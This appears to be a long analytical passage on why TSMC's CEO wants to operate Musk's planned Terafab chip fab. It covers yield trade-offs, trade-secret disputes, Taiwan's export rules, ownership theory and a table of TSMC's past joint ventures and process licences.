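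His remark about custom equipment probably understates what chipmakers do. The second company in the study by Appleyard and colleagues, a memory maker they call "Supreme Technologies", needed an etching step that no available machine could perform, so it developed the hardware with its supplier. About 90% of the steps in its new process were new, compared with a more usual 50–55%. The project ran roughly a year late, and managers later concluded that they should have introduced the new steps gradually, on a version of a product they already knew how to make. The researchers regard a new step on a new machine as the hardest task in process development, because engineers have to learn both at the same time. With Musk's custom tools, Terafab's staff would have to do this repeatedly.

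A faster line can also produce fewer working chips if the defect density rises. Suppose that modified tools make a line 20% faster but raise the defect density from 0.1 to 0.2 per square centimetre. On the simple formula, a fab making 1 cm² chips would produce about 9% more working chips. A fab making 8 cm² chips would see its yield fall from 45% to 20% and would lose nearly half its output of working chips. For the larger chip, the extra speed increases output only if the defect density rises by less than about 0.023 per square centimetre.

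The plan therefore makes most sense for small chips. It may suit memory particularly well, because memory chips are fairly small and contain spare cells that can replace faulty ones. Memory would also take most of the wafers that Musk eventually wants. But on a line making large processors with a TSMC recipe, Musk's freedom to modify the tools would clash with TSMC's need to keep them unchanged.

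Terafab would also have to find every fault in its custom machines by itself. When many fabs use the same model, its manufacturer sees the same faults in all of them and can share the repairs. Tesla has experience designing factory equipment, but for cars, where a slightly misadjusted machine usually produces a visible fault within minutes rather than a dead chip two months later. Even with cars, Musk admitted in 2018 that he had made a mistake by automating Tesla's factory too heavily.

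The purchases reported so far fit the first stage of Musk's plan, in which Terafab uses tools from established suppliers. *HPSP reportedly receives test equipment order for Musk's Terafab* (Wang, 2026) describes an order with a South Korean company for a machine that heats wafers in high-pressure hydrogen, which repairs flaws in transistors. *Elon Musk expands South Korean supplier network for Terafab* (Tsai, 2026) reports that by October, Tesla and SpaceX were approaching South Korean suppliers for almost everything from basic piping to testing components.

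The first EUV machine should arrive in mid-2027 and may sit idle until the research fab is ready, according to Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027*. Tesla's first test chip is due at about the same time, and because an EUV machine takes months to install and adjust, the chip almost certainly won't depend on it. A working chip would then be evidence that Tesla can run an older kind of process, but Tesla would not yet have done the hardest part of a leading-edge one.

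### Wei's "no shortcuts"

Six months before he set his condition, Wei had expressed doubts about building fabs quickly. When a JPMorgan analyst asked him about Terafab on the April call, Wei replied that Intel and Tesla were both customers and competitors of TSMC, and that a foundry needed leading technology, excellent manufacturing, good service and its customers' trust. He said a fab takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and another one to two years to reach its intended level of production.

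*TSMC to Elon Musk* (Nenni, 2026) treats the remark as advice to Musk. Wei was answering a question about Musk, but minutes later he used almost the same words to explain why TSMC could not quickly ease its own capacity shortage. Wei had an interest in making a possible rival look slow, but he also had good reason not to exaggerate TSMC's delays to investors.

Wei's figures, counted from the governor's announcement in August 2026, put the end of construction between August 2028 and August 2029, and full production between August 2029 and August 2031. Musk's target of volume production in the second half of 2028 fits that schedule only if construction goes about as fast as Wei thinks it can and "volume" means the start of the ramp.

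Wei said in April 2026 that TSMC had finished building its second Arizona fab and would begin volume production there in the second half of 2027. So even an experienced operator was allowing more than 14 months between finishing the building and producing in volume. At the same pace, SpaceX would have to finish its first building in Grimes County by about October 2027 to start volume production by the end of 2028. Having TSMC run the fab could shorten the ramp that follows construction, but it would do much less to speed up construction itself.

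## What would TSMC risk by letting a customer run its process?

Industry observers think TSMC may also want to run the fab to protect its know-how and its standing with other customers, though Wei did not mention know-how. 박 takes the condition to mean that TSMC might use Terafab's buildings or money as long as it kept control of manufacturing and know-how.

This reading is compatible with that of DigiTimes' sources, who took the call as a sign of TSMC's bargaining power. TSMC's revenue is on course to grow 44% in 2026, according to Chen, so it can be demanding. But bargaining power explains why TSMC can set conditions, not why it chose this one. A company that only wanted the best terms might have started with price or ownership.

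### What Musk's staff could learn

The company operating the line would see the process details that TSMC withholds from its customers and the measurements used to detect problems. It might also see records of failed experiments, from which a rival could learn what not to try. The operator's engineers would need most of this information to do their jobs, so a confidentiality agreement could restrict only what they did with it afterwards.

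Musk's plan to modify the tools would expose more of TSMC's process. An engineer who wants to speed up an etching machine has to know which films it etches, how deep, and how much error the next step will tolerate, while an operator that only followed instructions could run it knowing less.

It is less clear how much this knowledge would help Musk's companies. A recipe for one node does not explain how to develop the next, and TSMC has a large research organisation working on nodes that are years from production. A veteran analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) expected Terafab to take five to ten years to materialise, with no effect on TSMC in the short to medium term. But if TSMC licensed a working recipe, Terafab could skip some of the slowest work, which makes the estimate less reassuring.

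Musk's companies might never compete with TSMC for other customers, since Terafab is supposed to supply only Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. In that case, TSMC would lose a customer but wouldn't face a new rival foundry. TSMC's process data would help a rival sooner if it reached Intel, which is already a partner in Terafab and competes with TSMC for foundry customers. Intel's engineers could use the data immediately, while SpaceX would first have to build an organisation capable of using it. The Terafab team has also asked Samsung for support, according to a Bloomberg report that 박 cites. If a Musk company ran the line, TSMC would have to rely on that company to keep the data from Intel and Samsung.

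### The Tokyo Electron case

Two recent disputes show how much TSMC values process data. One involved Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest chip equipment maker and a major TSMC supplier. Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, had joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwan subsidiary. Between 2023 and 2025 he repeatedly asked former colleagues at TSMC for confidential data, which he photographed and copied.

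Tokyo Electron wanted TSMC to approve its machines for etching steps in volume production of 2-nanometre chips, and prosecutors said Chen Li-ming obtained the data to help the company improve the machines' performance (謝, 2026, *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*). TSMC was therefore guarding details of its etching steps even from a company that wanted to sell it the etching machines. Terafab's engineers would need much the same details to modify the tools on a TSMC line.

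A Taiwanese court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison on 27 April 2026. Three former TSMC employees received six, three and two years. Taipei Times (2026) reports that TSMC had noticed irregularities, investigated them internally and filed a complaint in July 2025. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* reports that on 30 July 2026 the Supreme Court rejected the last two appeals from former TSMC employees. A Tokyo Electron employee convicted of destroying evidence was still appealing then.

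The court gave Tokyo Electron's subsidiary a suspended sentence and ordered it to pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury, about US$5 million in total. The subsidiary accepted the ruling (Lee, 2026, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling in TSMC trade secrets case*). Tokyo Electron said that neither the court nor its own investigation had found organisational involvement, according to Newsday. The judge thought Chen Li-ming had mainly wanted to improve his own performance at work.

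TSMC said it had a "zero-tolerance policy" towards such violations, but it kept buying from Tokyo Electron. Wei told shareholders in June 2026 that Tokyo Electron was still an excellent supplier, according to DIGITIMES's *日本熊本二廠2028年投產目標不變 魏哲家強調TEL仍是台積電優秀供應商* (2026). TSMC can evidently work with a supplier after a serious leak, at least when it needs the supplier's machines and controls what the supplier's staff can see.

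### The suit against Lo Wei-jen

The other dispute concerns Lo Wei-jen, a former TSMC senior vice president who retired in July 2025 after 21 years at the company and almost immediately joined Intel as an executive vice president. TSMC sued him that November, citing his employment contract, a non-compete agreement and the Trade Secrets Act, according to *TSMC sues ex-SVP for allegedly taking secrets to Intel* (Chen, 2025). TSMC alleges that before he left, he accessed information on its 2-nanometre process and on A14, a later node (TechNode, 2025).

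TSMC argued there was a "high likelihood" that Lo had passed secrets to Intel, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel (Correct)* (2025). Intel denied the accusations. Tom's Hardware's *Ex-TSMC executive's homes raided in Intel trade-secret lawsuit* reported that prosecutors searched Lo's homes in Taipei and Hsinchu and seized digital devices.

In February 2026 the court allowed TSMC to freeze up to NT$750 million (about $24 million) of Lo's assets if it put up NT$250 million as security. A March 2026 court order records those terms and lets TSMC change the form of the security. The freeze keeps money available in case TSMC wins and does not mean that Lo did anything wrong. By July, Taiwan's economics ministry had confirmed the suspension of Lo's honorary fellowship at the state-backed research institute ITRI, according to ETtoday (2026). No court appears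 to have ruled on the substance of TSMC's claims by late November.

TSMC's concern extends to much older technology. In a 2026 court filing, it argued that data on a 0.13-micron process, a generation it introduced in the early 2000s, would let a competitor copy TSMC's success and greatly shorten its own learning curve. In a 2025 case, it sought to protect data on the thickness of a protective layer, the settings for a cleaning solution and the quality indicators of individual fabs. In both cases TSMC was asking the court to restrict copying of the evidence, so it had a reason to stress the data's value. Still, if TSMC guards a 0.13-micron process this closely, it will probably guard a leading-edge one at least as closely.

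TSMC has little reason to treat an American customer as safe just because it comes from a friendly country. The two prominent trade-secret cases of 2025 involved a Japanese partner and an American competitor, as the legal scholar 章忠信 (2026) points out in *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論*. Taiwan strengthened its trade-secret laws mainly out of fear of China, though, and some cases fit that concern. In July 2026 prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents, in a case that grew out of an investigation into a suspected Chinese military-linked spy network, according to James (2026) in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*.

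These disputes are weaker evidence that operating control prevents leaks. The Tokyo Electron data came from TSMC through its own employees, and Lo would have had access to the company's plans whoever ran its fabs. SpaceX could also hire TSMC's engineers without touching a TSMC production line. Control helps more with detecting leaks. TSMC noticed the Tokyo Electron leak because it could monitor its own systems and staff. If Musk's companies ran the computers and employed the engineers, TSMC would depend on them to notice and report leaks, even those that benefited them.

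### Taiwan's rules on technology abroad

The law that sent Chen Li-ming to prison protects what Taiwan calls "national core key technologies". According to 謝, these include chipmaking at 14 nanometres and below, and the special gases, chemicals and equipment it requires. The law punishes people who take such secrets, or disclose them without authority, for use abroad. It does not obviously stop TSMC from licensing its own process. But once a recipe was in Texas, TSMC would depend mainly on American courts to protect it, and Taiwanese prosecutors would find it much harder to question witnesses or search buildings there.

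A separate policy limits which nodes TSMC may use in its overseas fabs. Taiwanese companies need government approval for large foreign investments, and in April 2025 the legislature amended the Statute for Industrial Innovation to let the economics ministry refuse any that would harm national security or the economy. The government first described the limit as "N-1", meaning a fab abroad had to be at least one generation behind the newest technology at home. By late 2025, officials at Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council were describing a stricter "N-2" rule, which requires a two-generation gap. The gap appears to be set by government policy, not by the statute, so ministers could probably change it without new legislation.

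The effect on Terafab depends on whether officials count A16, the node between N2 and A14, as a full generation. TSMC plans to begin production of A14 in 2028, the year Musk wants volume production in Texas. The N-2 rule would then allow N2 at Terafab if A16 counts, but only N3 if officials treat A16 as a version of N2.

As officials have described the rule, TSMC would have to keep the same two-generation gap whether it ran the fab itself or licensed its process to a foreign operator. The approval process may differ, however. A fab that TSMC pays for is clearly a foreign investment, whereas a licence without any investment might instead fall under Taiwan's controls on exports of sensitive technology. If TSMC ran tools that SpaceX had paid for, the arrangement would not fit clearly into either category.

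Taiwan's government would probably object more strongly to a licence than to a fab run by TSMC, because a foreign company would then hold the recipe and Taiwan would have less power over it. But that is a judgment about how ministers would act. The lag rule alone does not explain why Wei insisted on running the fab.

### What other customers might fear

TSMC built its business on not competing with its customers, who include several of Musk's competitors. Google designs AI chips, and its parent company owns Waymo, which competes with Tesla in robotaxis. Amazon also designs AI chips, and its satellite internet business competes with SpaceX's. Both companies use TSMC to make chips, giving it detailed designs and telling it, often years ahead, how many wafers they expect to need.

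If TSMC made other customers' chips on a line run by Musk's staff, those staff could learn when a new product was coming, how large the chip was, how many wafers the customer had ordered and how well they were yielding. They could also see much of the physical layout from the photomasks, though reconstructing a modern processor that way would be very laborious. The order volumes and dates would be easier to use, because a competitor could tell from them, for example, if Google had doubled its order for next year, without having to understand the circuit.

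Apple's experience with Samsung suggests that customers take this sort of conflict seriously. Samsung made the main processors for early iPhones while selling phones that competed with them. Apple began moving the work to TSMC, which sold no phones, in 2014 and had finished by 2016. TSMC's technology was also improving, so the rivalry was probably only part of the reason.

The risk to other customers' designs largely disappears if Terafab makes chips only for Musk's companies, because no Google or Amazon design would be made there. Those customers might still object to SpaceX learning TSMC's process recipe. TSMC improves its process partly by studying the failures on all its customers' wafers, so the recipe would contain lessons from chips that SpaceX's competitors had paid for. Competing customers already benefit from those lessons when TSMC makes their chips, but none of them sees the recipe.

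Customers could also worry about their place in the queue. TSMC is short of experienced engineers as well as wafers. Wei's condition does little to solve this problem and may make it worse, because TSMC would have to send its own managers and engineers to a fab that served one customer group. A licence might require fewer of them once training was over. But a TSMC-run Terafab could also take over some of the chips that TSMC now makes for Musk elsewhere, which would free capacity for other customers. If TSMC ran the fab, it could decide how to balance these effects and tell its other customers that Musk was not making the decision.

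### Who would get the blame

If Tesla received faulty chips from a line that its sister company SpaceX ran on a TSMC recipe, SpaceX and TSMC would probably disagree about the cause. SpaceX could blame the recipe, while TSMC could blame late maintenance or a modified tool. Both might be partly right. A fault can take weeks to show up in tests, so the evidence might be gone from the machine by the time anyone looked for it.

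TSMC already takes responsibility for some faults that begin elsewhere. In January 2019 it found an abnormal ingredient in a supplier's batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. The affected wafers reduced that quarter's revenue by about $550 million. TSMC could trace the wafers, replace the material and decide which customers' orders to remake first. At a fab run by someone else, it would need permission to do any of this.

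The public may also associate a chip's poor performance with the company whose process was used to make it. In 2015 Apple had both Samsung and TSMC make the A9 processor for the same iPhone model. Owners checked which version they had and published battery tests comparing the two. Apple replied that battery life in real use differed by only 2% to 3%.

The risk to TSMC's reputation is probably smaller than the risk of leaks or of upsetting other customers. A contract could make the operator responsible for yield and bar it from using TSMC's name. TSMC's large customers employ specialists who can tell a weak process from a badly run fab. The damage would be worse if Terafab made chips for those customers too, because they would have bought from TSMC and received chips made by another operator.

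### What a contract leaves unsaid

A contract could address most of these risks with rules that ban visits by Intel's engineers, require approval for tool changes and divide liability for bad wafers. But a fab will run for decades, and nobody can list every decision in advance. A new type of fault may require an experiment that neither side foresaw, or a toolmaker may offer a better part only if its own staff can collect data from the line.

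The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart addressed this problem in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). They divided control over an asset, such as a machine or a factory, into specific rights, which a contract lists, and residual rights, which let the holder decide anything the contract leaves out. The two sides can still renegotiate, but the holder of the residual rights bargains from a stronger position because it can decide alone if the talks fail.

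This affects what each side is willing to invest beforehand. In a simple version of their argument, the two sides split the gain from reaching an agreement equally. Let V be the total value if they agree, and let d₁ and d₂ be what each side would get without an agreement. The first side then receives:

d₁ + ½(V − d₁ − d₂)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that TSMC could spend $600 million on a process improvement worth $1 billion at Terafab. If TSMC ran the line, it could install the improvement without asking anyone. Even if SpaceX refused to change the terms of their deal, TSMC might get $600 million of the value, with SpaceX assumed to get nothing extra. If they agreed on new terms and split the remaining value evenly, TSMC would receive 600 + ½(1,000 − 600) = $800 million, more than it had spent. If SpaceX ran the line, it could refuse to install the improvement, and neither company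 would gain anything without an agreement. An even split would then give TSMC only half of the $1 billion, or $500 million. Expecting this, TSMC would not spend the $600 million, although the improvement was worth more than it cost.

The same reasoning can favour giving Musk control. His companies would have less reason to invest heavily in custom tools if TSMC could refuse to use them. In Grossman and Hart's model, control should generally go to the side whose investment matters more to the joint result. That is probably TSMC on a line using its recipe, at least in the early years, but it could well be Musk on a memory line built around his own machines.

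Grossman and Hart defined ownership as holding the residual rights, so in their terms Wei was asking for much of what makes ownership valuable. His flexibility about who legally owned the fab was therefore a smaller concession than it appeared. SpaceX could own the building and even the tools, but TSMC would still decide how to handle each new fault, visitor and proposed change.

Even if TSMC ran the fab, the legal owner could still borrow against it, sell it or refuse to pay for an expansion, and would keep the building when the agreement ended. TSMC would have to settle in advance how long it could stay and what would happen to its recipe when it left. It would want protection against eviction at short notice and the right to erase the settings and measurements stored on the machines.

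### Chipmakers that have licensed their processes

The main reason to doubt that TSMC needs operating control is that chipmakers have licensed leading-edge processes to one another before. In April 2014 Samsung licensed its 14-nanometre process to GlobalFoundries, a US-based foundry, which dropped its own version and installed Samsung's at its fab in Malta, New York. The companies set up their fabs so that a customer could send the same design to either one, and GlobalFoundries later used the process to make AMD's Ryzen processors.

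Samsung licensed one of the most advanced processes of the time to GlobalFoundries, a direct competitor that ran the fab with its own staff. Samsung evidently believed that a licence with fees and restrictions on use gave it enough protection. GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre process in 2018, so the licence did not turn it into a lasting rival at the leading edge.

But TSMC lacks Samsung's reason for taking the risk. Samsung was trying to win customers from TSMC, and some of them wanted a second supplier in case one fab had problems. By sharing the process, Samsung could offer them two suppliers and more capacity, whereas TSMC already has more orders than it can fill. GlobalFoundries also had years of experience running fabs, so Samsung could expect it to use the process competently.

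A closer parallel to Terafab is Rapidus, a government-backed Japanese company founded in 2022 to make leading-edge chips. It had no production experience when it agreed that year to develop 2-nanometre technology with IBM. It sent engineers to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, to learn the process. IBM had given up its chip factories years earlier, so it had no foundry business for Rapidus to threaten. TSMC would be taking a much larger risk with SpaceX because its main business is making chips for customers.

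Licences have sometimes helped to create serious competitors. In 1983 Samsung licensed the design of an early DRAM chip from the American memory maker Micron. About a decade later Samsung was the world's largest DRAM producer, well ahead of Micron. In 1976 the American electronics company RCA licensed a chip process to ITRI and trained the institute's engineers, and ITRI's programme led to the founding of two foundries, UMC and TSMC. The licences were only a start, since Samsung and ITRI both spent years building on what they had bought, with government support. Even if Wei doubted that Musk's companies could repeat this quickly, he could still be cautious about giving them the same start.

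A contract could still reduce the risk a good deal. TSMC could license an older node, restrict it to chips for Musk's companies, keep Intel's staff off the line and reserve the right to inspect the fab. The older node would matter most, because even a complete leak would leave Musk's companies some way behind TSMC. Taiwan's two-generation rule already favours an older node. Protecting know-how is a plausible reason for Wei to prefer operating control, but a strict licence would give TSMC much of the same protection.

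## Has TSMC ever let a partner own or run a fab that uses its technology?

TSMC has let other companies own and run fabs that use its technology, so it has not always insisted on Wei's condition. In 2000 it licensed its newest processes to an American chipmaker for use in that company's own fab. But it has announced nothing comparable for leading-edge logic chips since then. Where customers have invested in its more advanced fabs, TSMC has kept majority ownership and operating control.

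### Customers that bought into TSMC's fabs

In 1996 TSMC founded WaferTech with three of its customers, Altera, Analog Devices and Integrated Silicon Solution (ISSI), to build a fab in Camas, Washington. Of the three, only Analog Devices already had fabs. TSMC (1996) announced that it would hold 57.23% of the shares and four of the seven board seats. Altera and Analog Devices took 18% each, ISSI 4% and private investors the rest. WaferTech had its own managers, led by a former Micron executive, but TSMC expected its own chairman, Morris Chang, to be WaferTech's chairman and chief executive.

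The fab was to open with a 0.35-micron (350-nanometre) process, which TSMC was only just bringing into volume production. FindLaw's *Purchase Agreement*, the partners' contract, also committed TSMC's affiliates to providing WaferTech with later processes by the time those processes entered production at TSMC's other fabs. TSMC was therefore willing to share ownership of a fab close to the leading edge, as long as it kept control.

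Under the contract, TSMC bought at least 85% of WaferTech's capacity and resold part of it to the partners. Each partner could buy a share of capacity up to 1.5 times its ownership percentage, and had to buy at least 0.85 times that percentage or pay for what it left unused. At the planned full output of 30,000 wafers a month, Altera's minimum would have been 4,590 wafers and its maximum 8,100. If all three partners had bought their maximum, they would have used 60% of the capacity and left 40% for TSMC's other customers.

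The partners could also station their own staff in the fab, audit its yields and copy detailed process records. They had to pay for any process changes they wanted, and TSMC could refuse them. So in 1996 TSMC thought it could give customers a good deal of information without letting them make the decisions. This is some evidence against the idea that TSMC needs operating control mainly for secrecy, although its know-how is worth far more today and the partners' records probably left out much of what an operator would need.

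The partners did not stay long. In December 1998, Altera's chief executive expected the investment to keep losing money for several more quarters (TSMC, 1998). Analog Devices was then cutting its stake to 4% and signed a separate long-term supply agreement with TSMC, so it evidently no longer thought it needed a large shareholding to secure its wafers. Two years later, TSMC agreed to buy out all three partners for about $500 million (TSMC, 2000).

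TSMC again shared ownership of a fab in 2021, when it founded JASM with Sony to build one in Kumamoto, Japan. Denso, which makes car parts, joined the next year with an investment of $350 million. TSMC also added 12- and 16-nanometre chips to the plan, which had covered only 22- and 28-nanometre ones, according to its *DENSO to Take Minority Stake in JASM* (2022). Toyota joined as part of the plan for a second fab, which brought the total investment to more than $20 billion, according to TSMC's *JASM Set to Expand in Kumamoto Japan* (2024). Just Auto reports that TSMC then owned 86.5% of JASM, Sony 6%, Denso 5.5% and Toyota 2%.

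The first Kumamoto fab began volume production at the end of 2024 with processes that TSMC had been using for years. The second may be much more advanced: TSMC originally planned to make 6- and 7-nanometre chips there, but in February 2026 Wei told Japan's prime minister that it now intended to make 3-nanometre ones. Production should begin in 2028. By then, 3-nanometre chips will no longer be the newest, but they will still be far more advanced than anything TSMC has made in a joint venture so far. TSMC's partners will together own only 13.5% of the Kumamoto joint venture.

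The fab in Dresden follows the same model. TSMC owns 70% of ESMC, which is building it, and the chipmakers Bosch, Infineon and NXP own 10% each. When TSMC announced the venture in 2023, it said it would operate the fab. NXP says the planned capacity is 40,000 wafers a month, using 28/22- and 16/12-nanometre processes. These processes will be at least 12 years old when production starts, which TSMC planned for the end of 2027. The European Commission approved €5 billion of German aid for the fab in 2024, on the understanding that any customer could order chips there. TSMC therefore probably valued the partners' money less than their orders and their help in winning over the German government.

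The Dresden fab has since come up in coverage of Terafab, including Seyfferth's summary of the DigiTimes report that Musk might concede. But none of the three European companies seems to have wanted to run the Dresden fab.

### Two fabs in Singapore

TSMC does not control SSMC, a Singapore chipmaker that uses TSMC's technology. TSMC founded the company in 1999 with the Dutch electronics company Philips and an investment arm of the Singapore government, and took 32% of the shares. Philips later spun off its chip business as NXP. In November 2006 NXP and TSMC bought out the Singapore investor, leaving NXP with about 61% and TSMC with about 39%, according to TSMC's annual report for 2022.

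The two shareholders must together buy at least 70% of SSMC's capacity, but TSMC never has to buy more than 28%. If TSMC bought only 28%, NXP would have to buy the other 42%. TSMC also agreed to transfer some of its processes to SSMC in return for a percentage of SSMC's sales, according to TSMC's *Material Contracts*. SSMC started production in 2000 with a process of about 0.25 micron, roughly a generation behind TSMC's newest.

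NXP owns most of SSMC, so SSMC is a clear exception to any rule that TSMC must own most of a fab that uses its processes. It is a less certain exception to Wei's condition. TSMC's shares alone don't let it run the fab, but it could still have a contractual right to approve process changes or appoint some of the managers.

A newer and clearer case is VSMC, a joint venture that NXP and the Taiwanese foundry Vanguard announced in June 2024 to build a $7.8 billion fab in Singapore. Vanguard owns 60% and operates the fab, and NXP owns 40%. The chips will go to NXP and to Vanguard's foundry customers, according to Flaherty's *NXP, Vanguard tap TSMC tech for VSMC 300mm legacy fab*. TSMC has no direct stake but supplies the processes under a licence it signed before construction began, as NXP's *VSMC to begin construction of 300mm fab in second half of 2024* confirms.

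Those processes range from 130 to 40 nanometres, and TSMC has mass-produced 40-nanometre chips since 2008. TSMC also owned 28.32% of Vanguard in June 2024, according to Taipei Times. Since 2004, Vanguard has had an agreement with TSMC to make some of its chips and pay royalties on any technology TSMC transfers. VSMC shows that TSMC will let another company run an entire fab on its processes, but the processes are old and TSMC owns a large stake in the operator.

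TSMC has gone further with a technology it is giving up. In 2025 it decided to stop making gallium nitride power chips, which are used in products such as phone chargers. It then had little left to protect, and that November it licensed the process to GlobalFoundries, a direct competitor.

### The licence to National Semiconductor

The most important exception dates from June 2000, when TSMC agreed to license several of its logic and memory processes, from 0.25 down to 0.10 micron, to National Semiconductor (TSMC, 2000). National, an American company that made its own chips, wanted newer processes for its fab in South Portland, Maine. It already owned the fab and ran it with its own staff.

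TSMC's newest process in volume production at the time was about 0.15 micron, so the licence covered some processes that it had not finished developing. TSMC described the deal as the first in which a foundry licensed leading-edge logic technology to a major company that made its own chips. Until then, foundries had usually paid such companies for technology. Chang called the agreement a landmark, and TSMC no doubt valued the recognition as well as the royalties.

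TSMC also gained access to spare capacity at the South Portland fab. Wei has a similar interest in Terafab's capacity, but in 2000 TSMC was willing to let the owner run the fab.

The licence is a poor guide to Terafab for three reasons. National had been making chips for decades and already had a working fab, whereas SpaceX and Tesla have never run one. The licence covered only the South Portland site, so National could not use the processes at its other fabs. And TSMC was then still trying to prove that a foundry could match the best companies that made their own chips, which it no longer has to do.

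The licence did not create a rival either. National later concentrated on analogue chips, which rarely need the newest processes, and Texas Instruments bought it in 2011. It is unclear how many of the licensed processes National put into production. TSMC may have concluded that the licence was harmless or that it was not worth repeating, and its later behaviour is consistent with both.

### Sony's new venture

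On 11 August 2026, about two months before Wei set his condition, TSMC signed a binding agreement for a venture in Japan that its customer Sony will control. The venture will make image sensors for smartphones in a fab that Sony has already built in Koshi, near Kumamoto. Sony will contribute about ¥465 billion in cash and assets, including the fab, and TSMC about ¥282 billion in cash, according to TSMC (2026). Sony will own about 60% and TSMC about 40%, according to Business Standard's *Sony, TSMC to invest $6.3 billion in next-gen image sensor microchips* (2026). Sony will be the sole controlling shareholder and plans to appoint the venture's representative director, the executive with legal authority to act for it.

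Of TSMC's arrangements, its joint venture with Sony comes closest to the ownership structure Musk might want. Sony supplies the building and holds the majority, while TSMC contributes money and process technology. Production is due to start in 2029. The companies have not disclosed the node, but Sony seems to need a finer one than its present 40-nanometre process, judging by the headline of Chen's *TSMC commits JPY282 billion to Sony sensor JV*.

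In the preliminary announcement in May, TSMC (2026) described putting the production lines into Sony's fab. Neither that announcement nor the one in August names the company that will run them. Sony controls the venture, which suggests that Sony will make the final decisions, but the venture also plans to use TSMC's "manufacturing expertise", which could mean anything from advice to daily operation. If Sony runs the lines, Wei was asking Musk for something he had not asked of Sony.

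He would have had reasons to treat Sony and Musk differently. Sony is the world's largest maker of image sensors and has run its own fabs for decades. Much of the know-how in a sensor concerns the pixels that catch the light, and Sony probably knows more about those than TSMC does. TSMC has no comparable gap in its knowledge of making processors, so Musk's engineers would mostly be learning from TSMC.

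### Does the age of the node explain the difference?

NXP is a partner in three of these ventures. In Singapore it is the majority shareholder of SSMC and owns 40% of VSMC, and TSMC controls neither through a majority stake. In Dresden, where the processes are newer, NXP owns 10% and TSMC runs the fab. NXP's experience as a chipmaker can't explain this difference, but the age of the process might. TSMC is willing to license a 40-nanometre process for royalties, but it keeps control of a 16-nanometre one even when that process is more than a decade old.

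But TSMC might run the Dresden fab simply because it provides 70% of the equity, whereas it has no direct stake in VSMC. It would be unlikely to put up that much and let a company with 10% run the production line. Ownership could also explain why TSMC ran WaferTech and JASM, where it held the majority too.

A process's age also doesn't explain the National licence, which included processes newer than any TSMC then had in volume production. A better explanation is that TSMC licenses a process when it expects to gain more from the licence than it could lose to a new competitor. Age matters because it usually indicates how much TSMC could lose. In 2000 a leading-edge licence brought TSMC prestige and badly needed capacity. By 2024 it was well ahead of other foundries, and only its older processes were worth more to it licensed than kept under its own control.

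In one earlier deal, TSMC at least briefly ran a fab that another company mostly owned. In 1999 it bought about 30% of the memory-chip business of Acer, the Taiwanese computer maker, took over management of the business and began converting its fab to foundry work. The deal gives some precedent for Wei's suggestion that TSMC might run Terafab without owning it, though Acer's business was struggling and TSMC merged it into its own in 2000.

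### Offers that came to nothing

TSMC has also turned down or denied proposals under which it would have kept operating control. In August 2012, when TSMC could not make enough 28-nanometre chips, Bloomberg reported that Apple and the phone-chip designer Qualcomm had each offered more than $1 billion for exclusive access to part of TSMC's production, and that TSMC had refused.

Chang had said that summer that TSMC might devote one or even two fabs to a single customer. But its finance chief, Lora Ho, said TSMC did not need customers' money and had to consider how it would use a dedicated fab once the customer's product changed. A fab that supplied only Musk's companies would raise the same problem at a far greater cost.

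Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a much bigger project in 2023 and 2024. According to the Wall Street Journal, he wanted investors to pay for dozens of new fabs, which existing chipmakers such as TSMC would run, with OpenAI as a major customer. The New York Times later reported that TSMC's executives thought the plan absurd when Altman spoke of 36 fabs and $7 trillion, a figure he has disputed. Wei told reporters in June 2024 that Altman was "too aggressive" for him to believe.

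Altman offered TSMC outside funding and the operating control that Wei later demanded of Musk, but that was not enough. TSMC would have had to staff the fabs, and if demand for AI chips had fallen short, the surplus capacity would have pushed down prices at its other fabs too. TSMC requires operating control to take part in a project, but control alone does not make the project attractive.

In March 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC had proposed a joint venture to several American chip designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Under the proposal, TSMC would run Intel's fabs but own no more than half of the venture. The Information reported in April that Intel and TSMC had reached a preliminary agreement that would give TSMC a 20% stake. Wei denied this on TSMC's earnings call two weeks later, saying that TSMC was not discussing any joint venture, technology licence or technology transfer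 with another company.

His denial was broad, but it concerned talks in April 2025 and does not strictly rule out earlier ones. The American government was also pushing for a rescue of Intel, so the reports may have described what officials wanted more than what TSMC had agreed to consider. If the reports were accurate, TSMC was already considering running fabs in which it held at most half the shares, which is close to what Wei left open for Terafab.

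### How far the pattern reaches

The table lists TSMC's main joint ventures and its most important licence. Ownership is shown as it was at or near the start, unless a date is given.

| Fab | Technology | Ownership | Operator | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaferTech, US, 1996 | 0.35 micron, near the leading edge | TSMC 57%, three customers 40%, others 3% | WaferTech, under TSMC's control | Partners and TSMC's other customers |
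| SSMC, Singapore, 1999 | About 0.25 micron, a generation behind | Since 2006: NXP 61%, TSMC 39% | SSMC, with NXP as majority owner | Mainly NXP and TSMC |
| Acer's memory fab, Taiwan, 1999 | Memory, converted to logic | TSMC about 30% | TSMC | Foundry customers |
| National Semiconductor, US, 2000 | 0.25 to 0.10 micron, leading edge | National | National | National, with spare capacity for TSMC |
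| JASM, Japan, 2021 | First fab: 28/22 and 16/12 nm | In 2024: TSMC 86.5%, three partners 13.5% | TSMC | Partners and other customers |
| ESMC, Germany, 2023 | 28/22 and 16/12 nm | TSMC 70%, three partners 30% | TSMC | Open to any customer |
| VSMC, Singapore, 2024 | 130 to 40 nm | Vanguard 60%, NXP 40% | Vanguard | NXP and Vanguard's customers |
| Sony venture, Japan, 2026 | Image sensors, node not announced | Sony about 60%, TSMC about 40% | Not announced | Sony's image sensors |

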